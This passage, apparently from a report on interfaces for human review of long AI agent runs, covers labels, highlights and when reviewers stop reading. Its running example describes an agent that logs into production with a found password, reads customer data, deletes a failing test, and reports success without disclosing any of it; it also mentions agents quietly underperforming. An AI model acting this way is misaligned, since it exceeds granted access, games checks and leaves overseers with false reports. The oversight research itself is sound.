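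The benefit of fitting more items on the screen thus depended on whether people could tell them apart. The same should hold for a screen that shows all 40 segments of the payment-service run. The reviewer can compare the segments at a glance if they are well named, but otherwise just has more of them to read.

Uninformative labels also waste more of the reviewer's time as the run gets longer. Suppose a reviewer with no useful labels opens the 40 segments in random order until they find step 341. On average they open 20.5 segments, which takes about two hours at half a minute a step. If a label leads them straight to the right segment, they can read it in six minutes.

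In a deep tree, small differences in scent can have large effects. Suppose every list has eight items and a reviewer opens each wrong item with probability 0.1. Each wrong list then leads to 0.8 further wrong lists on average, so the detour tends to die out. If the probability is 0.2, each wrong list leads to 1.6 more on average, and the number of wrong lists tends to grow with each level until the reviewer reaches the bottom of the tree or gives up. Pirolli made this point about websites in *Rational Analyses of Information Foraging on the Web* (2005). A run by a thousand agents needs many more levels than the payment-service run, so it also needs better labels.

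### Deep and broad menus

If each extra level adds another chance to choose wrongly, broad lists should be safer than deep ones. Studies of computer menus mostly support this, but only up to a point.

In 1985, Landauer and Nachbar had people find one of 4,096 numbers or words by working through menus with 2, 4, 8 or 16 choices each. People were fastest with 16. Each choice was a range, such as the numbers from 1 to 256, so the right one was always clear. The labels in most menus, and in most agent runs, leave some doubt about which one to pick.

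Larson and Czerwinski tested menus of that kind in *Web Page Design* (1998). They arranged the same 512 items in three ways, tried to give the links in each arrangement good scent, and asked 19 experienced web users to find particular items.

| Arrangement | Choices before reaching an item | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 links, then 8, then 8 | 3 | 58 seconds |
| 16 links, then 32 | 2 | 36 seconds |
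| 32 links, then 16 | 2 | 46 seconds |

The arrangement with the most links on its first page was not the fastest. The deepest arrangement was the slowest, probably because each of its top-level links had to cover 64 different items. Labels that cover so much tend to be vague, and "Check the upgraded service against realistic data" is vague too.

The payment-service run also has three levels of short lists, so it resembles the slowest arrangement. A designer could print all 40 segment names on the first screen, under headings for the six subgoals. That would remove one choice and give the reviewer more specific words to judge by, but 40 names would take longer to read than six. Larson and Czerwinski's participants knew what they were looking for, so their times are a better guide for a developer tracing a known error than for a routine safety review.

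### Small data cues on controls

A label can include pictures as well as words. Willett, Heer and Agrawala (2007) proposed *Scented Widgets*, which are ordinary controls, such as sliders, radio buttons and drop-down lists, with small pictures of data added. A slider for choosing a year might have a tiny bar chart along it showing the number of records for each year, so the user can see which years have data before moving the slider.

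In one experiment, people explored a set of data using controls that showed other users' activity. People new to the data made up to twice as many unique discoveries when the controls showed this activity as when they didn't. The difference disappeared as they became familiar with the data. Most reviewers see a given agent run only once, so they are more like the newcomers.

The timeline and subgoal list of an agent run could carry such cues for search matches and for steps that changed something outside the project folder. Reviewers' own activity may also be useful. Websites use visitor activity to point people to popular pages, but a team that divides up a long run should probably use it to find segments that few colleagues have opened. If a bar shows that three colleagues have already opened a segment, a reviewer has reason to try another one.

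### The Claude Code dispute of early 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prints lines in a terminal, a text-only window, as it works. These lines used to include the names of the files it read and the patterns it searched for. Version 2.1.20, from January 27, 2026, replaced the names with lines such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)". In the release notes, Anthropic announced only that these collapsed lines would change tense, from "Reading" during the work to "Read" afterwards. It did not mention that the file names were gone.

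Many developers were annoyed. Several explained on the programmers' forum Hacker News that they used the file names to catch mistakes early. One had often seen from the names that the agent needed more context, and had interrupted it before it wasted thousands of tokens. A chief technology officer said that in a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names may belong to entirely different parts of the business. They wanted to check in the first three seconds that the agent was looking in the right place, then turn to another task. Another developer asked what use it was to know that the agent had read two files.

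Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave Anthropic's reasons in the same discussion. When the product came out almost a year earlier, the agent could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By the time of the discussion, it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained that the output was overwhelming. A terminal has little room, one font size and unreliable colors, and some terminals draw text very slowly. The team wanted to show the most relevant information and let users ask for more, which Cherny called progressive disclosure. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before the release. Cherny reported that most users preferred it but conceded that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

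The Register, a technology news site, reported on February 16 that Cherny had earlier defended the change on GitHub, where developers had filed complaints. He said it would help them focus on code changes and command output, and asked them to try it for a few days. Some people did want less output, including one Hacker News participant who wanted an option to hide all the code and see only summaries, plans, decisions and questions.

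Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode, an existing setting that had printed almost everything. Cherny said it now showed the file paths again but hid the agent's reasoning and other details, which users could still see by pressing Ctrl+O. It still printed the full output of subagents, which handle parts of a task for the main agent, but he promised to fix that in the next release.

Verbose mode kept its name after its behavior changed, and the outdated label put people off a feature they wanted. The technology officer insisted on not wanting verbose mode, and Cherny replied that it now did exactly what the officer was asking for. Another participant suggested that renaming it would have been better, having found that users get less confused by a renamed button than by a familiar one that does something new.

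One developer thought verbose mode worked fairly well but found that the more detailed view, opened with Ctrl+O, showed details for only the last four messages and hid the rest behind Ctrl+E. Cherny blamed slow terminals and said he would try showing the last 10 to 20 messages.

The most serious objection came from a screen-reader user who ran technology at an accessibility company. A screen reader speaks text aloud in order, so its user cannot skim long output. This user had relied on the short lines with file paths, and now had to choose between "Read 3 files", which was useless, and verbose mode, which the user described as reading out subagent transcripts, reasoning and whole files. The user argued that the change had taken a convenience from sighted users but had left this user unable to trust the tool. Cherny recommended the reworked verbose mode. The user asked whether it would speak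 only the file paths, as before, because every additional line takes time to hear.

This objection applies to layered summaries in general. Nielsen's design assumes that people can skim the top level and open the parts that interest them. Someone who hears the text one line at a time can't skim, so each label has to be short and still contain the fact that matters.

### What changed by late 2026

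Anthropic soon restored some of the missing information. According to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), a February 17 release made the display show the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent is working on it. This helps a developer who watches the first few seconds, but it is less useful to someone who comes back an hour later, after the name has gone. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) describes an open-source tool, built outside Anthropic, that shows which files the agent used.

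In March, Anthropic extended the short lines to connected outside services, collapsing the agent's reads and searches there into a single line that names the service. By May, a line might read "Called slack 3 times", according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. This is a little better than "Read 3 files" because it names the service, but the reader still can't tell whether the agent looked up a colleague's name or posted a message to the whole company.

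By July, Claude Code also had an opt-in screen reader mode that prints plain text in order and starts each message with a spoken label. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with a screen reader* lists labels such as "tool:" for the agent's actions, "tool error:" for an action that failed, and "Permission Required:" for a question that needs an answer. These labels help listeners jump to the kind of message they want. The guide doesn't specify whether the lines for file reads include the file names, which the original complaint was about.

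As of November 2026, Claude Code still collapses tool results, and Ctrl+O still opens the detailed transcript. According to Anthropic, users of a newer full-screen display can also click a collapsed result to expand it within the summary, so they no longer have to find their place in a long transcript. Users can also choose a shorter view that shows only their last request, a one-line summary of the agent's actions with counts of changed lines, and the final answer.

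Qwen Code's *Compact Mode Design* compares Claude Code with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba that has the opposite default. Qwen Code shows detailed output unless the user turns on compact mode, and it saves the choice. In Claude Code, the shortcut shows the details temporarily. Reviewers need good labels with either default, because a run of several hours is too long to read in full.

### Why a count gives no reason to open anything

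In Pirolli and Card's terms, the label "Read 3 files" lets a reader estimate how long it would take to read the details, but not what they would gain. The label is the same whether the agent read three relevant files, three irrelevant ones, or two relevant files and a list of passwords.

A short calculation makes the fault precise. By Bayes' rule, a label changes the odds that a segment contains a problem as follows:

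$$\text{odds after reading the label} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{problem})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{no problem})}$$

In the payment-service run, two of the 40 segments contain a problem, so before reading a label, the reviewer has odds of 1 to 19 that a given segment is bad, a probability of 5%. The label "Ran 12 commands" is about as likely on a sound segment as on a bad one, so the probability stays at 5%. If "used an account outside the task" appears on half of the bad segments and 2% of the sound ones, it is 25 times as likely on a bad segment. That label raises the odds to 25 to 19, a probability of 57%.

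Counts can be useful. "Deleted 1 file that existed before the run" is a good reason to look because most segments have no such deletion, while almost every segment has some reads and commands. An unusual number can also help. If an agent reads 300 files to correct one spelling mistake, something may have gone wrong.

### Three labels for one segment

Nine of the twelve steps in the segment with step 341 used the test database. The other three are step 341 itself and the steps just before and after it, in which the agent listed the old settings folder and counted the matching rows. Here are three true labels for the segment:

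| Label | What a reviewer can infer | What the reviewer can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| "Ran 12 commands" | It will take about six minutes to read | What the commands did, or how this segment differs from most others |
| "Compare query results" | The work fits the subgoal, and this is a good place to look if the new queries return wrong results | Which data the agent compared, and how it got access to them |
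| "Compare query results. **Exception:** production login with a password found at step 58; read customer table. **Used:** test database (9 steps), production database (1), old settings folder" | The agent left the test system, used an account it had found for itself, and saw customer data | Why the agent did this, how many records it read, and whether someone had approved it |

A developer investigating a wrong result could work with the second label. A safety reviewer would need the third, which also lists the steps to look at next, 58 and 341.

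The label puts the exception before the routine objects because narrow windows cut off long labels and many people read only the first few words. It has about 30 words, so 40 labels this long would take about five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most labels could be shorter, since segments without exceptions need only a purpose and perhaps the most important objects.

As with the overview, a model can describe the purpose and a program can extract the objects from the tool logs. Recognizing an exception requires comparing those objects with what the user allowed, which is easy if the instructions name the permitted systems but hard if they only ask for a working upgrade.

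### When the writer of the label missed something

A label can only cover what its writer noticed, whether that's a person, a model or a fixed rule. If a model mistakes step 341 for an ordinary database query, it might label the segment "Compare query results using test data". This is a natural mistake, since nine of the twelve steps did use test data. But the label is worse than "Ran 12 commands", because it gives a safety reviewer a reason to skip the segment.

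Suppose four reviewers each have time to open ten of the 40 segments. With bare counts, they choose independently at random, so each has a 25% chance of opening the segment with step 341, and there is a 68% chance that at least one of them does. If that segment's label wrongly lists only test data, all four may leave it until last and never open it. Adding more reviewers won't fix this, because a misleading label can cause all of them to make the same mistake.

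Informative labels can still be more useful than bare counts. If they lead a reviewer to the problem half the time and away from it the other half, the reviewer still finds it twice as often as by choosing at random. But the problems that stay hidden are the ones the writer failed to understand, and those may well be the strangest and most serious, so it makes sense to open a few segments at random even when all the labels look harmless.

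A second agent can catch some omissions. Claude Code has an optional feature, off by default, in which a side agent rereads the conversation during longer tasks and looks for one thing the user might have missed. One example in Anthropic's *Interactive mode* is a trade-off that Claude made without pointing it out. The side agent has no tools, so it can't open a file to check a claim. It uses the same model as the session, so it may share some of the main agent's blind spots.

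Designers can also show where each part of a label came from. In the third label above, "production database (1)" comes from the logs, while "Compare query results" is a model's interpretation. If the two are styled differently, a reviewer can give more weight to the logged facts and treat the model's stated purpose as a claim to check.

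## Highlighting suspect steps and what happens to the unmarked ones

Many reviewers will skim a screen of 40 segment names and may miss even a good label, so designers often add highlights, such as a warning icon or a red line, beside items that deserve a look. In the payment-service run, a red triangle beside "Compare query results" would probably bring a reviewer to step 341 faster than any wording could. But if the program that places the triangles recognizes the production login and misses the deleted test, the reviewer might be more likely to overlook the test than if the display had no triangles.

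### What a highlight does to attention

A red icon among gray ones stands out at once, however long the list is. Without such a mark, people have to inspect items more or less one by one. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, gives a standard formula for the average time this takes:

$$ST = a + \frac{tN}{2}$$

N is the number of items, t is the time to inspect one of them, and a is the time to confirm and report the find. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, about halfway through. A perfect mark leaves only one item to inspect, so the time falls to a + t. If there is nothing to find, people have to inspect every item, which takes a + tN.

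Many runs in a routine safety review contain no serious problem, but the reviewer can't know this without checking. Highlights save time on such a run only if the reviewer skips the unmarked segments, which is safe only if the highlighting program rarely misses a problem.

The main risk is *attentional tunneling*, which means staying with one source of information, explanation or goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm of neglecting the others. This definition comes from the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2005), as quoted in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016). Wickens and Amy Alexander later applied the idea to pilots who manage or prioritize their tasks badly. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines flight 401 became so absorbed in a landing-gear problem that they ignored audible warnings about their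 descent, and the plane crashed.

By this definition, a reviewer who spends most of the time on highlighted segments may or may not be tunneling, depending on what the other segments contain and how serious a miss there would be. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, lists several conditions that produce tunneling. Two of them, dealing with a fault and complacency about automation, fit a reviewer with a marked trace.

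### Finding the tank and missing the nuclear device

The classic experiments come from military research. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes an experiment in which 16 people, half of them soldiers or reservists, sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched the terrain for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow in the display pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier.

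In about one search in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device near a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it. The participants knew that it might appear and that reporting it took priority over everything else. The experimenters also gave it higher contrast than the other targets.

The mines allow a clean test of the arrows because they appeared both with and without them. People found the marked mines much faster and with about the same accuracy. But marking one object made people more likely to miss another nearby. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier but only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank.

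The arrow may not explain all of this gap, because tanks and soldiers also look different. Each search also ended as soon as the participant reported one object, so anyone who reported the tank first could not report the device. The arrow led people to the tank sooner and left them less time to notice anything else. The response times fit this explanation, since people who did find the device near a tank found it slightly faster than people normally found a tank. The arrow may therefore have affected when people stopped looking more than what they could see.

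A reviewer who finds one problem in an agent's run can keep looking for others, but might not. If they open the highlighted production login, reject the run and send it back, they have stopped looking in the same way, and the deleted test may still be missing from the next version.

### Unreliable cues

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), sixteen military personnel searched for targets with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. Cues again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. But participants more often found unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were partly reliable. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, adds that neither more realistic scenery nor control over movement through it directly changed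 people's trust.

If reviewers react in the same way, a better highlighter will leave fewer problems unmarked, but reviewers will be worse at finding those that remain. The improvement can still be worthwhile, since the additional problems the highlighter marks may outnumber the additional ones reviewers miss.

People also follow wrong cues. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people look for an object among 48 in a room, some with cues that were wrong on 17% of trials. The cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people followed most blindly when it was wrong. Warden found the same tendency in three later experiments, on a desktop screen, in a headset and in virtual reality. Cues made the search more efficient in all three, and people showed only a trend toward missing an unmarked high-priority target, so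 attentional tunneling was less clear than in the experiment with the nuclear device.

Wrong marks may do more harm than missing ones. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 people to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. Icons marked the tanks with 25% to 100% reliability. The errors were unmarked tanks for one group and marked houses for the other. The false icons hurt performance more than the missing ones. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people did better with a system that missed up to 70% of targets than they did alone.

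This is encouraging for highlights that miss a lot, but all the targets in Monfort and colleagues' pictures were tanks, so people knew what an unmarked target looked like. A completely useless system of this kind would also just have left them with an ordinary picture. A reviewer who sees a triangle at the production login may not know to look for a deleted test too. Participants' trust and sense of effort also changed less than their performance did, so people may not notice how much bad marks are hurting them.

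### Marks on mammograms

For decades, radiologists have used computer-aided detection programs that highlight suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The radiologist decides what to do about each spot.

In *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments* (Zheng et al., 2001), seven radiologists read 209 images without marks and with four different sets of marks. Each set marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and had either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The most accurate set improved the readings significantly. With less accurate sets, performance fell, and the radiologists missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas.

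This seems to contradict Yeh and Wickens, whose participants found more unmarked targets when cues were less reliable. The difference may arise because extra false marks take readers' time and attention away from the rest of the image, whereas an occasional error mainly reduces their trust in the marks. The tasks also differ in so many ways that neither result supports a confident prediction about agent runs.

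Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked the eye movements of 47 people without medical training as they searched noisy images. For some, a program marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people without marks missed equivalent ones. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify targets, and they had no clear benefit or harm. In both experiments, people with marks looked at less of the image.

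Results from clinics were disappointing. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) analyzed mammograms of about 222,000 women at 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced detection software. At those seven, the false-alarm rate among women without cancer rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies increased by almost 20%. The share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no benefit in a study of digital mammograms from about 324,000 women. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

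Newer software has done better. MASAI, a Swedish trial, split about 80,000 women into two equally large groups. In one group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots in those with high scores. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination. Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists found 244 cancers in the first group and 203 in the second, with 44% fewer readings in the first. Marks can therefore save a lot of work and increase the number of cancers found. But a radiologist still read every examination, while many reviewers of agent runs will use highlights to decide what not to read.

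### How well programs find the decisive error

For agent runs, the best-measured task is finding the *critical error*, the earliest step where acting correctly would have turned a failed run into a success. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues compared their program, TrajDebug, with seven leading models that were just given the trace and asked to name the step. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

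| Failed runs | Average length | Best result from simple prompting | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks | 29 steps | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Large coding tasks | 120 steps | 17.4% | 24.4% |
| Average over seven sets of runs | 50 steps | 31.3% | 34.1% |

All the methods were less accurate on longer runs. The others got 35% to 50% right on short runs and less than 15% on long ones, while TrajDebug stayed above 20%. TrajDebug's layers are full, medium and brief versions of each step. When Qi and colleagues replaced them with a trace cut off at a fixed length, TrajDebug's average accuracy on the customer-service and coding tasks dropped from 39% to 18%.

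When agents search the web, there are few clear tests of whether a step was right. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed searches averaging 73 messages. Their program has a model examine each trace in three ways: as a whole, backward from conditions that the answer doesn't meet, and forward through the agent's decisions. The model then checks the three reports against the evidence and picks one suspect step. With GPT-5.5, it picked exactly the right step in 45% of cases. In 59%, the step fell within a short range that a person had judged acceptable.

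Using three different procedures worked better than repeating one. On a sample of 300 runs, using the general procedure three times instead lowered exact accuracy from 49% to 46%, and replacing the final comparison with a vote lowered it to 44%. Designers who want better highlights should therefore combine different checks rather than repeat the same one.

A highlighter could catch more or fewer problems than these percentages suggest. It could catch more because a display can mark several segments, while each program had only one guess, and because a highlight on the right segment is useful even if it's a few steps off. It could catch fewer because the programs didn't have to determine whether the run had failed, and each run had one decisive error to find. The payment-service run succeeded at its task, so neither of its problems is a critical error in this sense. Programs built to find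 the causes of failures could perform much worse, or better, at finding misconduct.

An agent can also misbehave without taking any single forbidden step, for example by quietly doing worse work than it should on one kind of task. A program that looks for a decisive step may find nothing to mark, because in any single run an abandoned solution could look like ordinary difficulty. The difference from the agent's work on other tasks might become visible only when somebody compares many runs.

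### Late errors and repaired errors

A highlighter that checks only the beginning of a run will miss many critical errors. In Liang and colleagues' collection, 46% of them fell in the final third. The critical step typically came 40% of the way through when the agent never looked in the right place, and 84% of the way through when it accepted an answer that broke an explicit condition. Agents made nearly 17 more tool calls on average after the critical error, so the evidence of a mistake can appear long after the mistake.

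Many other errors don't need a highlight, because the agent repairs them. Qi and colleagues had people annotate 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical errors, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% had no further effect.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied such repairs in ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 runs with 1,403 errors. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. They recovered from 55% of errors in desktop and browser application tasks and 33% in a separate group of web tasks. Recoveries typically took two or three steps, though the longest took 78. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those in which they recovered from some but not all, about the same as when they recovered from none.

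A display could therefore have far fewer highlights if it left repaired errors unmarked or marked them faintly. This is sensible for a developer who wants to know why a run failed, but it can hide misconduct. In the payment-service run, a program might count the deletion at step 212 as the agent's recovery from its failed repairs. The agent also read customer data at step 341, which it cannot undo. Rules for dropping highlights should apply only to mistakes in the work, never to actions the agent had no permission to take.

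### Checking only what a model proposed

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know where the problems really are. People can't easily read more than a thousand long traces to find out, so Liang and colleagues used a model to help them:

1. They collected 3,500 runs by eight models, and a program identified 1,674 with a wrong final answer.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read each of these traces along with the correct answer. It proposed a few regions where the critical error might lie, with a short reason for each.
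3. One of four annotators checked the proposals against the trace. The annotator could correct them, move the critical step or reject them, and then wrote the final label.
4. The annotators discarded runs that they couldn't label, for example because part of the trace was missing or because several errors were equally responsible.

This left the 1,243 runs. The annotators were in a similar position to a reviewer with highlights, though they had more training and a detailed guide. Their instructions were to trace the wrong answer backward and then read forward to the first harmful decision, so they could look beyond the proposed regions.

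Liang and colleagues did not measure how many problems lay outside those regions. That would require someone to label some of the runs without seeing the proposals. Each run also had only one annotator, so there are no second labels to compare. If annotators tended to accept plausible proposals, some labels reflect what Claude Opus 4.6 flagged, and a highlighter that misses the same problems would get credit for agreeing with it. Liang and colleagues reduced this risk by not testing that model, but they did test its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8, so there is no obvious sign that being related to Opus 4.6 helped.

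Qi and colleagues used more annotators per run, with three people labeling each one, and kept the labels on which at least two agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.91 for customer-service runs but only 0.67 for the long coding runs. Some of the programs' apparent errors on long runs may therefore be defensible answers.

For ReInBench, two models independently annotated each run, and three researchers checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers went back to the whole trace. This catches errors that only one model missed, but errors that both missed don't trigger a review of the whole trace.

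### Eight marked segments out of 40

This example uses assumed numbers to show when highlights help. A program marks 8 of the 40 segments in a run like the payment-service upgrade, and those 8 contain 70% of the problems. The marks lead a reviewer to read those segments more closely and spot 80% of the problems in them. A reviewer who reads the whole run without marks spots 60% of its problems.

If the reviewer reads only the marked segments, the share of problems found is

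$$0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.56$$

or 56%, compared with 60% for reading everything. But eight segments take 48 minutes and the whole run takes four hours. For a fifth of the reading, the reviewer finds nearly as much.

The advantage is larger when time is short. A reviewer with 48 minutes and no marks who reads eight random segments would find 12% of the problems on average. A reviewer with four hours could read one run in full or only the marked segments of five runs. If each run has one problem, reading one run in full finds 0.6 problems on average, and reading the marked segments of five finds 2.8.

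The outcome depends largely on how many problems the program catches, and also on how well people read the unmarked segments when they read everything with the marks visible. The following table assumes that they spot either 60% of the problems in those segments, as they would without marks, or only 30%, because of tunneling.

| Problems in marked segments | Found by reading only those | Found by reading everything, 60% spotted in unmarked segments | Found by reading everything, 30% spotted in unmarked segments |
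|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 66% | 45% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 70% | 56% | 74% | 65% |
| 90% | 72% | 78% | 75% |

If the program catches more than 75% of the problems, a reviewer who reads only the marked segments finds more than the 60% they would find unaided. If the reviewer reads everything, marks that catch 70% of the problems help even with strong tunneling, unless the reviewer misses more than 87% of the unmarked problems. When the marks catch only 30%, the reviewer is worse off if they find fewer than about half of the unmarked problems.

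The calculation overestimates how well highlights work because it treats every problem as equally likely to be marked. A program usually catches some kinds of problem reliably and others never. Suppose it always recognizes deleted tests but never a borrowed password. If the agent borrows a password in a hundred runs, reviewers who read everything will catch about 60 of these cases, and reviewers who read only the marked segments will catch none. Only the first group will learn that the agent borrows passwords and be able to improve the program to detect it.

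The 80% may also be optimistic. The payment-service run has two problems, so a program that catches 70% marks 1.4 of them on average, and the other 6.6 marks are false alarms. A reviewer who opens several segments without problems in a row may start to read the rest less carefully.

### Ticks and "completed" marks

A green tick beside a segment is also a highlight, but it discourages people from looking. The word "completed" beside a subgoal has the same effect, as does a gray font for anything a program classifies as routine. The user studies below include an experiment by Microsoft researchers that tested green check marks on agent runs.

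Suppose the display in the example puts a tick on the 32 segments without a warning. Before seeing any marks, the reviewer should give each segment a 5% chance of containing a problem. The program leaves 0.6 of the two problems unmarked on average, so the chance for a ticked segment is 0.6/32, or about 1.9%. The tick is real evidence that the segment is sound, but it is weaker than it looks. If the program catches each of the two problems independently, the chance that at least one of them is behind a tick is

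$$1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$$

so a reviewer who skips all the ticked segments will miss something in about half of such runs.

The meaning of a tick is often unclear too. It can mean that the agent reported the work as finished, that an automatic check found no problems, or that a person read the steps and approved them. In the payment-service run, "Get the tests to pass" is complete, so a tick beside it would be correct in the first sense, even though the agent deleted a test during that subgoal.

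A safer display leaves unchecked segments blank and states what each check covered, such as "no logins outside the test system". A designer can also reserve ticks for narrow facts that a program has confirmed. "All 146 original tests still exist" would not get a tick here because one of them is gone.

### Graded marks, stated miss rates and reading first

Designers can try to keep the benefit of highlights while reducing the neglect of everything else, for example by grading the marks. A program could give the production login a strong mark and an unusual edit a weak one, and show a score for every other segment, so that reviewers know what to read first instead of seeing segments only as suspect or safe. MASAI shows that such scores can work when they determine how closely people read. If reviewers stop after the strong marks, they are treating a low score as a sign that a segment is safe.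 The designer also needs test results to know whether a segment that scores 8 is in fact more serious than one that scores 5.

Another way is to state how much the program misses. "8 segments marked; in tests, this check missed 3 in 10 known problems" gives a reviewer more reason to keep looking than "8 warnings". The evidence for this is indirect. Yeh and Wickens found less tunneling when cues were less reliable, but they changed the cues themselves rather than a statement about them. Monfort and colleagues told participants that some systems would be more accurate than others and let them practice with a very bad one, but errors still hurt performance. A miss rate for known problems is also weak evidence about new kinds, and people overlook rare problems more easily anyway.

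The third approach is to hide the marks until the reviewer has read the run. This protects the first reading from tunneling, unless the reviewer becomes careless in the expectation that the program will catch the rest. With the numbers from the example, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Time | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the marked segments | 48 minutes | 56% |
| Read everything without marks | 4 hours | 60% |
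| Read everything with marks visible | 4 hours | 65% to 74% |
| Read everything, then reread the marked segments | 4 hours 48 minutes | Up to 82% |

The last figure assumes that the two readings miss problems independently:

$$1 - (1-0.60)(1-0.56) = 0.824$$

In practice the result will be lower, because a problem that was hard to spot the first time is usually hard to spot again.

Nobody can read a run of two billion tokens in full before looking at the marks. Instead, the program can first show the overview without highlights and ask the reviewer to choose a few segments to open, perhaps along with some picked at random, and show the marks only after that. In the payment-service run, a reviewer who notices that there were 146 tests before the run and 145 after it would choose "Fix failing tests" and find the deletion, even if the program had marked only the production login.

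## When reviewers stop at the top level

If a display of the payment-service run has no highlights and all 40 segment names look harmless, the reviewer can approve the run after reading the overview or start opening segments. Approving it at that point can be the right decision, because every segment takes time to read and most contain nothing wrong.

### When opening a segment pays

A simple model treats each segment as a small bet. Opening it pays if

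$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the segment contains a problem, and q is the chance of noticing the problem after opening the segment. L is the loss avoided by noticing it, and c is the time spent reading, both in minutes of work.

Take a reviewer who skims the twelve steps of a segment in 3 minutes. Two of the 40 segments contain a problem, so p is 5%. Assume that the reviewer notices 60% of problems and that catching one saves 120 minutes of repairs later. The expected gain is

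$$0.05 \times 0.60 \times 120 = 3.6$$

minutes, which is more than the 3 minutes of reading, so the reviewer opens the segment. The margin is thin. A careful reading takes 6 minutes, and at that price even a reviewer who noticed everything would only break even.

Suppose the segment has a reassuring summary, such as "Compared the results of the old and new queries and found no differences", and the reviewer's estimate falls to 2%. The expected gain drops to 1.4 minutes, so the reviewer leaves the segment closed. That choice is rational given the estimate, so the issue is whether the overview justifies the estimate.

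By Bayes' rule, a reassuring summary justifies lowering the probability that a segment is bad from 5% to 2% only if bad segments get such summaries at most 39% as often as sound ones do. If every sound segment gets a reassuring summary, the summarizer has to expose at least 61% of the bad segments. The ordinary summary of the payment-service run exposed neither of the two bad segments.

How much the summaries must expose before a reviewer can sensibly skip the rest depends on the size of the loss:

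| Loss avoided by catching a problem | Opening pays if the chance of a problem is above | Share of bad segments the summaries must expose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4.2% | 17% |
| 10 hours | 0.83% | 84% |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | 98% |

A deleted test might take two hours to restore, while unreported access to customer data could easily take a company a hundred hours to deal with. Summaries reliable enough for catching deleted tests would then be far too unreliable for catching access to customer data. Reviewers also spend their own time reading but seldom bear the whole loss from a missed breach, which also harms the company and its customers. A reviewer who considers only their own time and losses will therefore stop too early, even with accurate beliefs about the risk.

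People describe their own checking in similar terms. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. One checked the work at first but stopped after deciding that the system was doing a good job.

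Designers can raise or lower the estimate. Asisof, Sou and Nißen argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* (2026) that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate users to verify an answer, based on an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. This works only where the agent or the summarizer has registered some doubt. The payment-service agent reported its work as complete and gave no sign of doubt about either problem.

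### Rare problems are harder to notice

In the model, the chance of noticing a problem is fixed, but people are worse at noticing things they rarely find. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this for people searching pictures for a target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most a tenth of the pictures contain one. The same article cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners.

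Detection rates keep falling as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind these figures, found that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

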